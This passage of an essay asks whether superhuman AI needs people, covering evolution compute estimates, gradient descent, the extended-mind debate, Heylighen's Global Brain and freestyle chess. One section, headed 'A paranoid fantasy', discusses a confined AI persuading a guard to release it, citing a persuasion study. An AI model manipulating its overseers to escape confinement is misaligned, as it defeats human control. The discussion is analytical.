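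| Task | Arithmetic operations | Compared with training GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | half |
| Training GPT-6 Astra | almost 10²⁷ | 1 |
| Repeating evolution (Shulman and Bostrom, low end as printed) | 3 × 10³⁸ | 300 billion times |
| Repeating evolution (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 100 trillion times |
| Repeating evolution (Shulman and Bostrom, low end from their inputs) | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 300 trillion times |
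| Repeating evolution (Shulman and Bostrom, high end) | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 3 trillion trillion times |

The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Cotra's estimate is 14 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the gap would close in 20 years, but the rate is very unlikely to last. Internazionale reports that the energy needed to train the largest models is doubling every year and by 2030 may be comparable to what New York uses now. If it kept doubling for 20 years, it would reach about a million times today's level.

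The estimates could be wrong in either direction. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* objects that Cotra counted the computation in the animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their world. Evolution already had a physically realistic world to work in. Simulating an exact copy would take an infeasible amount of computation, and Shulman and Bostrom calculated that robots learning in the real world might take millions of years to repeat important developments. But they thought an artificial setting that rewarded abstract reasoning would probably be a better place to evolve a mind than a copy of nature.

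Engineers could also avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection doesn't favor intelligence specifically, and a bigger brain uses more energy and delays maturity. Much of the selection goes into competition between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought avoiding this waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and had no good way to tell which. With a reduction of 25, a large training run would have enough computation for even the most demanding version they considered, while a reduction of 5 would not be enough for the least demanding. They doubted the reduction would be large enough, and so far they have been right, since nobody has repeated evolution on a computer or is close to doing so.

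### Why evolution's success is poor evidence

Optimists can still make the looser argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, clever engineers should manage it before long. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec both reasoned this way. Moravec compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people mastered it.

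Shulman and Bostrom found a flaw in this argument. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Either way, everyone who can ask which is true lives on a planet where it evolved. Its evolution on Earth is therefore poor evidence that it evolves easily.

The same problem affects the sceptics, who treat billions of years as a measure of difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The easiest lock takes 0.01 hours on average and the hardest takes 100, and we hear only about people who open all five in time. In those cases the hard locks each take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours, even if one of them would normally take a million years. So the time evolution took on Earth doesn't show how long it would usually take, let alone how long an engineer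 would need.

The evolutionary record suggests that human intelligence required only a few "hard" steps, meaning steps that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Earth may stay habitable for about 5.5 billion years, and humans appeared with about 1.1 billion left. With seven hard steps, only (4.4/5.5)⁷, or 21%, of the planets that ever produce intelligence would have done so this early. With 100 hard steps, the share would be about two in ten billion. It is also very likely that no more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

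Some abilities have also evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. So do crows and elephants, whose lines also split from ours long ago. These seem unlikely to be separate flukes, although all these animals may have inherited some feature from the worm that arose by luck.

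How much weight to give all this depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss in which God creates ten people in numbered rooms on heads and a thousand on tails. You are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Heads is then 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people are after tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence for tails, which creates 100 times as many people. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

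The self-indication assumption almost rules out the hypothesis that intelligence had a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of evolving, because that hypothesis implies so few observers. This is a strong conclusion to reach without empirical evidence. The self-sampling assumption leaves the question to evidence from fossils and octopuses, which Shulman and Bostrom thought gave perhaps moderate support to the optimists. Neither assumption can be used to estimate the resources needed to build intelligence.

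### Training instead of selection

Capable systems arrived without closing the gap because their designers trained neural networks by gradient descent instead of running a blind search. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient descent works out how the error would change if each parameter moved a little.

Take a toy model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, whose error is (*a* − 3)² + (*b* + 1)². Both start at 0, so the error is 10. Calculus gives the slope of the error for each parameter, which is −6 for *a* and 2 for *b*. The rule is to move each parameter against its slope:

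*new value = old value − step size × slope*

With a step size of 0.1, *a* rises to 0.6, *b* falls to −0.2 and the error drops to 6.4. Selection would instead change *a* and *b* at random and keep the new pair if the error was lower, without determining which change had helped.

With two parameters the difference is small, but the largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A procedure called backpropagation calculates all the slopes together, using about twice the computation of making the prediction. Measuring the same slopes by trial and error would mean nudging each parameter separately and rerunning the test each time, so a single step would take hundreds of billions of tests. Natural selection is somewhat more efficient than that, because it tests many variants in parallel and sex combines improvements that arose in different individuals, but it still keeps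 or discards whole organisms.

Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a design that somebody has chosen. People decide how the parts of the network connect, what it trains on and what counts as an error, and they have become better at this much faster than Cotra expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander traces the main error in her forecast to this point. Cotra assumed that better methods would make each unit of computation about 1.3 times as effective every year, but the actual figure was about 3. Over five years that is the difference between a fourfold gain and a gain of more than 240. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part. (Alexander also gives her evolution estimate as 10⁴⁵, but her own sum comes to 10⁴¹.)

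Chislenko was right that faster hardware by itself would produce only fast insects. Internazionale gives the example of GPT-1, a small model that OpenAI trained in 2018 with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Given the opening "Albert Einstein is known for…", it produced a rambling scene in which Albert takes a late-night phone call from a woman called Veronica and then gets into the shower in his pyjamas. Running GPT-1 on a computer 50 million times as fast would only have produced such scenes faster. OpenAI instead put over 50 million times as much computation into training GPT-6 Astra. Chislenko had left out training as a source of better designs. In training, the machine works out most of the details, so engineers don't have to.

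It also undermines Hsu's doubt about progress without comprehension. Internazionale reports that for the past decade researchers have regularly obtained more powerful systems by training with more computation and data, a pattern the industry calls a scaling law. This is a very good example of people systematically improving something they don't fully understand. The same record counts against Vinge's assumption that engineers must understand a mind before they can build one.

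Wilczek's argument about connections fails because machines can make up for their limited wiring with speed, which he granted they have. A unit in an artificial network can have thousands of inputs even though no chip is wired that way, because the software stores the connections as numbers and a fast processor works through them. Seven years after Wilczek's forecast, as Alexander notes, AI systems were completing tasks that take people hours. They ran on chips that still could not repair or copy themselves.

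### What the human text supplied

The objection is weaker because engineers didn't start from nothing, and they might have failed if they had. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, including proofs, recipes, legal arguments and working computer programs. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains that could write such things, and people took thousands of years more to work out what to write. A model can learn methods such as long division from examples instead of having to invent them.

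The comparison between 10²⁷ and 10⁴¹ is not quite fair to the sceptics, because the figure for the training run leaves out the computation needed to produce the people who wrote the training text. Hsu could reasonably say that evolution had already done the most computationally demanding part of the search, and that AI companies used the results without repeating it. Nobody has shown that a machine could reach the same general ability in 10²⁷ operations without any human writing or other human examples.

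This concession supports augmentation less than it may appear to. Vinge's first premise was that humans already contain a solution to the hardest problems. Engineers can use that solution by giving people better tools or by training a machine on what people have written. The machine needs human work to learn, but it doesn't need a human at the keyboard afterwards, so it still counts as autonomous AI. Vinge borrowed a conjecture from the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith that life grew on crystals before it could do without them, and such a machine's dependence on people is similarly temporary.

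### Abilities that nobody wrote down

Text is a much poorer record of abilities that people use without knowing how. Wilczek pointed out that we can't explain how we walk or how we build up a three-dimensional world from partial information on the retina. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while people have been writing for about five thousand. If lack of time is still a problem for machines, it should show up in these old abilities, because they owe the most to evolution and authors could pass on the least about them.

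Vision does not fit this prediction well. Hsu noted in 2015 that neural networks had recently surpassed people at some narrowly defined tasks, including image recognition. Recognising an image is much easier than finding one's way around a crowded kitchen, but it is part of a very old ability, and machines could do it before GPT-1 was generating text. Researchers had large datasets to train these networks on, so a shortage of examples may hold machines back more than the age of the ability does.

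Robots' hands seem to be further behind, although the evidence is thin. Nautilus asked in June 2026 why a robot still can't hold a pipette when AI can design molecules that a chemist never would. There is good reason to expect this difficulty. People have written down far less about what their fingers feel than about what they think. A robot that has to gather this information for itself can do so only as fast as the physical world allows, however fast its chips are. Simulated practice helps only as far as the simulation behaves like real objects. Chislenko's complaint about slow rounds of testing therefore still partly applies here.

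The evidence on learning from few examples is more mixed. A child may hear about 100 million words before adolescence, while the largest language models train on many trillions. By that measure, training is extremely inefficient. But a trained model can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its instructions, and the child also had help, from a brain that evolution had prepared. The trillions of words may replace some of that preparation. If so, training data gave the models some of what evolution gave the child, using a tiny fraction of the resources evolution did.

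People can therefore still contribute to work that needs skilled hands. A chemist can carry out an experiment that an AI has designed, and for now the two may get further together than either could alone. But Licklider refused to call this kind of arrangement symbiosis.

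## The Global Brain proposal: intelligence spread over people and machines

In 2012 Francis Heylighen argued that superhuman intelligence could arise only in a self-organising network of people, computers and other technology, which he called the Global Brain. On this view, a chemist and the AI that designs her experiments are parts of one larger system that does the thinking. This is a form of the replacement claim, because it implies that superhuman AI cannot arise without people. Part of its appeal comes from the philosophical view that people already think partly outside their heads.

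### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. One of their examples was Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that a player needs about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape mentally, but only about 300 to choose the button and rotate it on the screen. Players often rotated a shape just to find out whether it would fit, and Clark and Chalmers counted this as part of the player's thinking. They argued that a process outside the head is thinking if we would readily call it thinking inside the head, a claim philosophers call the parity principle.

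Their best-known example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the exhibition too, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers thought the same was true of Otto before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. An exact double of Otto whose notebook gave the address as 51st Street would have a different belief, although nothing inside his head was different.

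A surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, or she could drink too much, and nobody denies on those grounds that she has beliefs. The possibility that someone could steal the notebook is likewise no reason to deny that its owner's beliefs can include what is written in it.

A notebook qualifies only under certain conditions. Otto rarely acts without consulting his when it is relevant, he can find the information easily, and he automatically trusts what he reads. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this was necessary. They thought another person might also meet the conditions, such as a partner in an unusually interdependent couple who remembers names for both. The Internet would probably fail several of the conditions, at least for most people in 1998.

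### The pencil and the mathematician

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, also philosophers, thought the whole idea rested on a simple mistake. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answers on Clark's behalf that it was coupled to the mathematician. The mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, is to conclude that a thing is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. A nerve interacts closely with a muscle and makes it contract, but it is not part of the muscle.

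Adams and Aizawa would look instead at the kind of process that goes on inside the object. They propose that thinking involves non-derived content, which is their term for representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because people agreed on what such marks mean, just as they agreed that a stop sign means "stop", but Inga's memory has its meaning without any such agreement.

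Clark answered in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that the two sides were largely talking past each other. *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010) quotes his explanation that coupling mainly establishes ownership, as when dense traffic between the two halves of the brain makes them belong to one thinker. The notes object that owning a thing doesn't settle whether it is part of your thinking or merely your tool. That seems right, but Clark also has the parity principle, which counts the notebook coupled to Otto as memory because of the job it does. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher also reject the charge of fallacy, but in *Cognitive Spread* they require the whole system to take responsibility for what it means, which a loose network of strangers and programs would have trouble doing.

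Adams and Aizawa also cited evidence suggesting that brains process information differently from devices. Brains could process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while mobile phones, DVD players and digital cameras could not. Software now does all three. Their view could still be right, since two systems may share an ability and work in very different ways, but they can no longer support it by pointing to what devices can't do.

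The outcome of this dispute hardly matters to the question of whether augmented people will come before thinking machines. Even if Clark is entirely right and Otto's mind includes his notebook, it doesn't follow that a tool needs a mind. Otto's notebook is useless without him because it can't look anything up or walk to the museum. A machine that could do both would work without Otto, and the parity principle does not rule out such a machine. If anything, the principle strengthens the case for thinking machines, because anyone who judges a process by what it does, and not by where it happens, should be willing to accept that thinking could happen in a data centre with no person involved.

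Clark puts people at the centre of cognition. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes his view that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound", then challenges it with the reverse case, in which a machine is at the centre and people are its resources. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* suggests that machines could benefit from people's different abilities, much as people benefit from tools. A simple example is a program that shows blurred house numbers to website visitors and collects their readings.

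### Chatbots as notebooks

In 2025 Clark applied the thesis to generative AI. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, quotes an interview in which Clark expects people to get used to extending their minds with personalised AI. Clark says outside information counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows. New Scientist also reports his concern that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable if a power cut takes those services away.

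A chatbot meets some of the conditions in *The Extended Mind* better than others. Many people consult one all day and can reach it within seconds. But Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself, while a chatbot generates answers that its user has not seen before and so cannot have already accepted.

Automatic trust poses more of a problem. Under the override rule, if the person accepts every answer, the team is exactly as accurate as the machine alone. So as a person trusts a chatbot more completely, it better qualifies as part of their mind, but they add less to its answers. Otto doesn't have this problem because his notebook contains only what he put there.

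### The brain in a vat

Heylighen was criticizing Chalmers, who co-wrote *The Extended Mind* but believed its thesis less strongly than his co-author did. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) examined the old idea that machines more intelligent than people would design better machines, which would design better ones still. He restated the argument for his critics in a second article, also called *The Singularity*. He argued that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, and machines more intelligent than people within decades of that. Some decades later, there will be machines as far beyond the cleverest people as people are beyond mice. He allowed that a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a lack of interest could prevent any of this. He had also considered keeping early systems in a sealed, simulated world until people knew whether they were safe.

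Heylighen thought that a program in a sealed world would be a brain in a vat, and that it would never become intelligent enough to worry about. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to regulate one's actions in a changing world, so as to reach one's goals in spite of disturbances.
2. This takes senses to notice a disturbance, effectors such as hands to do something about it, and values to distinguish better outcomes from worse. Living things acquired theirs by evolving.
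3. A closed program has no senses, effectors or evolved values.
4. A program that keeps improving itself without input from outside settles at a fixed point, where further rounds change nothing.
5. People, computers and sensors connected by the Internet have what the closed program lacks, so superhuman intelligence must take the form of such a network.

The idea of regulation comes from cybernetics, which was also Ashby's field. A thermostat, about the simplest regulator there is, measures the temperature of the room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. The setting is its only value, and somebody else chose it. On this view, a program cannot be intelligent without a world to act in.

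Heylighen illustrated the fixed point by taking the square root of 100 again and again. The results are 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33, 1.15 and so on. After *n* rounds the number is

*100 to the power of 1/2ⁿ*

The exponent halves each time and approaches zero, so the number approaches 1. The same happens if you start with a million or with 0.01, which rises toward 1. The starting number soon makes little difference. Similarly, a program that works only on its own output would eventually have nothing new to work on.

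This can happen, but it depends on the rule. Repeated doubling turns 100 into 200, 400 and 800, and the numbers keep growing without limit. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had similarly objected to Chalmers that each improvement might be much smaller than the one before, and the total might approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each generation as more intelligent than the last by at least some fixed amount, δ. The gain after *n* generations is then at least *n* × δ, which grows without limit as *n* increases. This definition rules out a mathematical limit, but whether real machines would keep improving by at least δ remains an open question.

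Heylighen could have used a stricter argument. A closed program with finite memory and no randomness has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat itself forever. It would therefore have to stop improving eventually, but possibly not for a very long time. A memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

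### How the network would learn

Heylighen expected the Global Brain to organise itself as people and programs adjusted to one another, without anyone designing it. In the 1990s he and Johan Bollen had worked on a small version, in which the links between web pages changed with use, somewhat like connections between neurons. When many readers went from page A to page B, the link became stronger. When they went on from B to C, the software added a direct link from A to C.

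Suppose readers of a page about coughs keep moving to a page about asthma, and then to one about inhalers. After a while the software will add a link from the page about coughs to the one about inhalers, without any author putting it there. The readers contribute judgement, since they know what they are looking for, and the software counts and records their choices. Each visit makes the network slightly more useful, which attracts more visitors. Search engines and online shops now learn from people's choices on an enormous scale. However, the method can only be as good as those choices, and a popular link can lead to a bad page.

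This goes some way beyond the example of Otto and his notebook. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes the extended mind, in which an outside resource becomes part of one person's thinking, from distributed cognition, in which people, artefacts and established practices share the work. The Global Brain is a case of distributed cognition. No one person has recorded the connection between coughs and inhalers, as Otto would in his notebook, and there may be no single reader who believes it.

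Vinge had listed large networks "waking up" with their users as one of his four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Heylighen made it the only one, and his premises don't justify that. Even if a closed program cannot become superhuman, an open one with cameras, robots and an Internet connection might, as might a network that includes people. Chalmers made this point in his reply, arguing that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, engineers can give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems. He found Heylighen's remarks about values intriguing, but noted that Heylighen's only reason was that values need a rich environment, so the objection would not apply to an AI in such an environment.

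### More's surge and Chollet's civilisation

The philosopher Max More took a more moderate position in a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay. He had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he doubted that it would quickly lead to anything much more intelligent. Even a very fast thinker has to run experiments and wait for the results, and it needs money and the cooperation of slower people and firms. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity seemed to improve. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from better integration of humans and machines, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". More's claim is mostly about speed, and it is much easier to defend than Heylighen's because it allows for autonomous AI.

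François Chollet, the creator of a popular neural-network library, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a critical response, quotes him as saying that human intelligence is "largely externalized" and belongs to our civilisation more than to our brains. He observed that children who grow up in the wild do not acquire language, and he doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He thought our surroundings were the bottleneck, so a better brain by itself would achieve little.

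Chollet also denied that there is such a thing as general intelligence. He cited a theorem that no method of solving problems does better than chance when one averages over all possible problems. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the real world is much more orderly than the average of all possible worlds. Yudkowsky's example is an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails,

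*probability of heads next = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)*

The rule gives heads a probability of 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Someone who always predicts heads with 73% confidence will do slightly better than the rule on a coin with that bias and worse on most others. The rule is therefore more general, though it is useless where the past doesn't help predict the future. People are more general still, because they would also notice if heads and tails alternated.

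Yudkowsky's best evidence about stored knowledge came from the board game Go. Go masters learn from other masters and from a huge collection of past games, and the program AlphaGo started from records of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started from scratch, played against itself for three days and became vastly better than any human. Yudkowsky added that human civilisation must have taught itself in a similar way, because it had no one else to learn from.

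AlphaGo Zero is also a problem for Heylighen's argument. Its programmers gave it the rules of Go, which determine who wins, and it needed nothing else from outside. It may have been approaching a fixed point, but if so, that point was far above the best human player. Go is an unusually favourable case, since few real problems have complete rules and an undisputed winner. But a limit on self-improvement protects people's place in the system only if it stops machines at a low level.

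### Open programs

Language models bear out part of what Heylighen and Chollet said, because they did not become capable in isolation. After the IBM program Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Heylighen remarked that its knowledge came from records that people had made. The same is true of language models on a far larger scale. Developers also have people compare a model's answers and then train the model to produce the kind they preferred, which gives it a rough substitute for evolved values.

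A language model can write a request in a fixed format, such as for a web search or to run a program. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. If the program crashes, the model reads the error message, changes the program and tries again. This is regulation in Heylighen's sense, with a goal, an action and a correction, and the cycle can repeat hundreds of times without human involvement. Models also work in teams, where one divides up a job, several others do the parts and another checks the results.

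*The Intelligence Explosion*, a blog post, describes an argument by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas that every earlier explosion of intelligence was social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and law stored knowledge in institutions that outlasted their members. Heylighen would agree, but the argument doesn't show that people must be included, since a society can consist of programs.

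His premise that intelligence needs input from outside has therefore held up fairly well, but he was wrong to assume that people must keep supplying it. Nobody has built a machine that is superhuman at everything, and the first one could still be a network that includes people. But his argument gives no reason to expect this once software can search, act and check its own results.

The claim that AI needs a body has held up better for physical work. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, treats humanoid robots as a condition for self-sufficient AI. For now people build the chips and keep the power stations running, so in a loose sense every AI system belongs to a network of humans and machines. But Heylighen's claim is interesting only if people have to take part in the thinking, because physical dependence alone would also make farmers part of a mathematician's intelligence.

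### A "paranoid fantasy"

Heylighen was especially dismissive of the fear that a confined AI might manipulate people, perhaps into releasing it. He called this close to a "paranoid fantasy".

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how good AI is at changing people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

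| Persuader | Average shift compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a public tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI writing at human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

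In another experiment, AI and professional canvassers each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people made a new donation decision four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

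This doesn't show that an AI could talk a guard into letting it out. The participants were paid volunteers with no instructions to resist, and releasing an AI is a bigger step than giving 21 pence to charity. A guard could also insist on short, slow messages, but even then the AI would be about as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater. The effects fade, but the guard would have to give in only once. Heylighen may have been right that the scenario is unlikely, but it's no longer reasonable to dismiss it as a fantasy. In any case, companies connected the leading models to the Internet because that makes them more useful, so the models didn't have to persuade anyone.

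Persuasive software is also a problem for the Global Brain itself, because Heylighen's network relies on people for judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that it had made things up was only 0.05. If software can change people's opinions by producing a great many claims, people's choices partly reflect what the software has told them. A network that learns from those choices is learning partly from its own output, which is what Heylighen warned a closed program would do.

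## Chess: a human-machine partnership from beginning to end

Heylighen thought a superhuman system would still need people for their judgement. Chess players tested a small version of that idea for about 20 years, in tournaments where people and programs chose the moves together. The record of this experiment is unusually full, from the first proposals to the point where the human stopped making a visible difference.

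The British AI researcher Donald Michie suggested a human-machine partnership in chess in 1972, and Vinge put computer-assisted tournaments into his 1984 novel, *The Peace War*. Vinge proposed real tournaments of this kind in a 1993 essay. Programs could already beat almost every human, and he wanted to know how a human might use that strength to produce even better chess. He hoped that admitting human-computer teams to tournaments would help research on augmentation as much as admitting computers had helped AI.

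Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, while he was world champion, and the next year he tried playing with a computer's help. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the first "Advanced Chess" match, between Kasparov and Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had a PC running the chess software of his choice. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but their match with computers ended in a 3–3 draw.

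Kasparov's explanation was that the machines cancelled his advantage in calculation by checking both players' tactics. Six games is a small sample, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the computer helped Topalov more than it helped Kasparov. Because no computer played alone in León, the match could not show whether a grandmaster with a program was better than the program alone.

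### Two amateurs and three computers

A better test came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that anyone could enter with any mixture of people and computers. According to Kasparov, teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest machines. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Steven Cramton, a soccer coach, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, both from New Hampshire, won the tournament, though neither was a grandmaster.

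The two winners described their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). Their American ratings, 1685 and 1381, were typical of club players. They used three ordinary computers, including one that belonged to Cramton's father, and relied mainly on two chess programs (or engines), Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

They did much of their work before the games. They studied openings and their opponents' habits, and Stephen had tried out one line in hundreds of games between engines. In the final they played it against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had a human helper. On move 16 they pushed a pawn to f6, an idea Stephen had found in a correspondence game. By then they had gained two minutes on the clock, because they were playing prepared moves quickly while Dobrov had to think.

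Once the preparation ran out, they usually picked up to three candidate moves, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. Each of them explored different lines, and they compared the engines' evaluations of anything promising. They knew which kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge. They also watched for the horizon effect, in which an engine searches a fixed distance ahead and misses something important just beyond it. A person could help the engine find what it had missed by following a line further and restarting the search from there.

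The amateurs sometimes overrode the engines. On move 23 against Dobrov, nearly all their engines recommended advancing a pawn on the edge of the board. They moved their queen instead, because they thought Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen to make progress in the centre. They won the game, though that doesn't prove the queen move was better. In an earlier match, however, they could not reach a clear conclusion about a complicated position in the time available, chose a bad move and were probably in a losing position.

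### What one tournament can support

Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. People have since quoted this as a general rule about working with computers, but one tournament is weak evidence for such a rule.

Cramton and Stephen beat Dobrov with one win and three draws. If the last four teams had been equally strong, each would have had a one-in-four chance of winning the event, so luck could easily explain the order in which they finished. The result became famous because it was surprising. Few people outside chess would have heard about it if a grandmaster with an expensive computer had won.

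The later tournaments complicate the story of the amateurs' victory. *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* (2026), a history compiled from other accounts, lists the winners of all eight events held from 2005 to 2008. Hydra, playing without human help, won the second. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won two more, and he was not a weak player and had a good machine. People working with engines won seven of the eight events, which is more impressive than the amateurs' victory, but less so if most of the entrants were such teams, since they would then have won most events anyway.

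Calling the winners "weak humans" is also misleading. They were weak at chess when unaided, but they had practised getting good analysis out of engines far more than most grandmasters had. The better process was largely this expertise. The tournament supports the modest conclusion that the expertise was worth something in 2005 and that a chess rating did not measure it.

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. He checked the moves with Stockfish 4, a stronger engine from 2013. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choices. But when he ranked performances by the average size of their errors, the teams took slightly less than half of the top places.

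That is good evidence that teams found strong moves unusually often, and weaker evidence that they played better overall. The comparison was a little unfair to the teams, because many of the best computer performances came from matches with longer time limits. Using an engine to grade moves also penalizes strong human moves that the engine evaluates incorrectly. The teams probably had an edge in those years, though a smaller one than Kasparov's account suggests.

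### When the edge disappeared

Some people already doubted that the partnership would last. In *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, Chow (2010) replied to a mailing-list claim that a human with a computer was much better than either alone. He wrote that the human contribution "keeps shrinking" and pointed out that the amateurs' victory came two years before Rybka rose to the top of computer chess.

The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a hopeful example in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*. By that November, in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he was warning that a turning point might be near. Capitalist Imperialist Pig's *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013) quotes the central passage, in which the human's contribution depends on the time allowed. At 30 or 60 seconds a game, the human had long since stopped helping. At 90 minutes a game, the best teams had beaten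 programs in about 2008, but some commentators thought this was no longer true. At a day per move, people still added something.

Most accounts put the end between 2014 and 2017, and the two dates rest on very different evidence. The earlier one is mainly an inference from the strength of the engines. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), also by Regan, put the engine Komodo 8 at nearly 3,300 on the Elo scale, which turns a difference in rating into a prediction:

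*weaker player's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10 to the power of gap/400)*

Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2,882 that year, the highest any human had reached. With a gap of roughly 418 rating points, he would be expected to score 8 out of 100 over 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. *The Future of AI* estimates the rating of Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, at 3,653, which would reduce Carlsen's expected score to about 1 out of 100. These figures are rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

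We also can't tell from the gap in strength between humans and engines when the human stopped being useful. Cramton and Stephen were already far weaker than their programs, yet they seem to have improved the programs' play. A person can help by spotting some of the engine's mistakes, and a player who would lose every game against the engine might still be able to do that.

Results from 2014 point against the claim that human-machine teams were finished. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that Anson Williams and his helpers won a two-month event with 20.5 points from 29 games. Arno Nickel, who wrote the report, described the entrants as 30 highly skilled freestyle players, so the result mostly shows which team was best. It doesn't settle whether the teams were better than engines alone.

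The case for 2017 rests on the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament in which an engine called Zor came first and the best human-machine team came third. This is direct evidence, but again from a single tournament. Kasparov said that same year that a team with the right operator could still beat the best computer.

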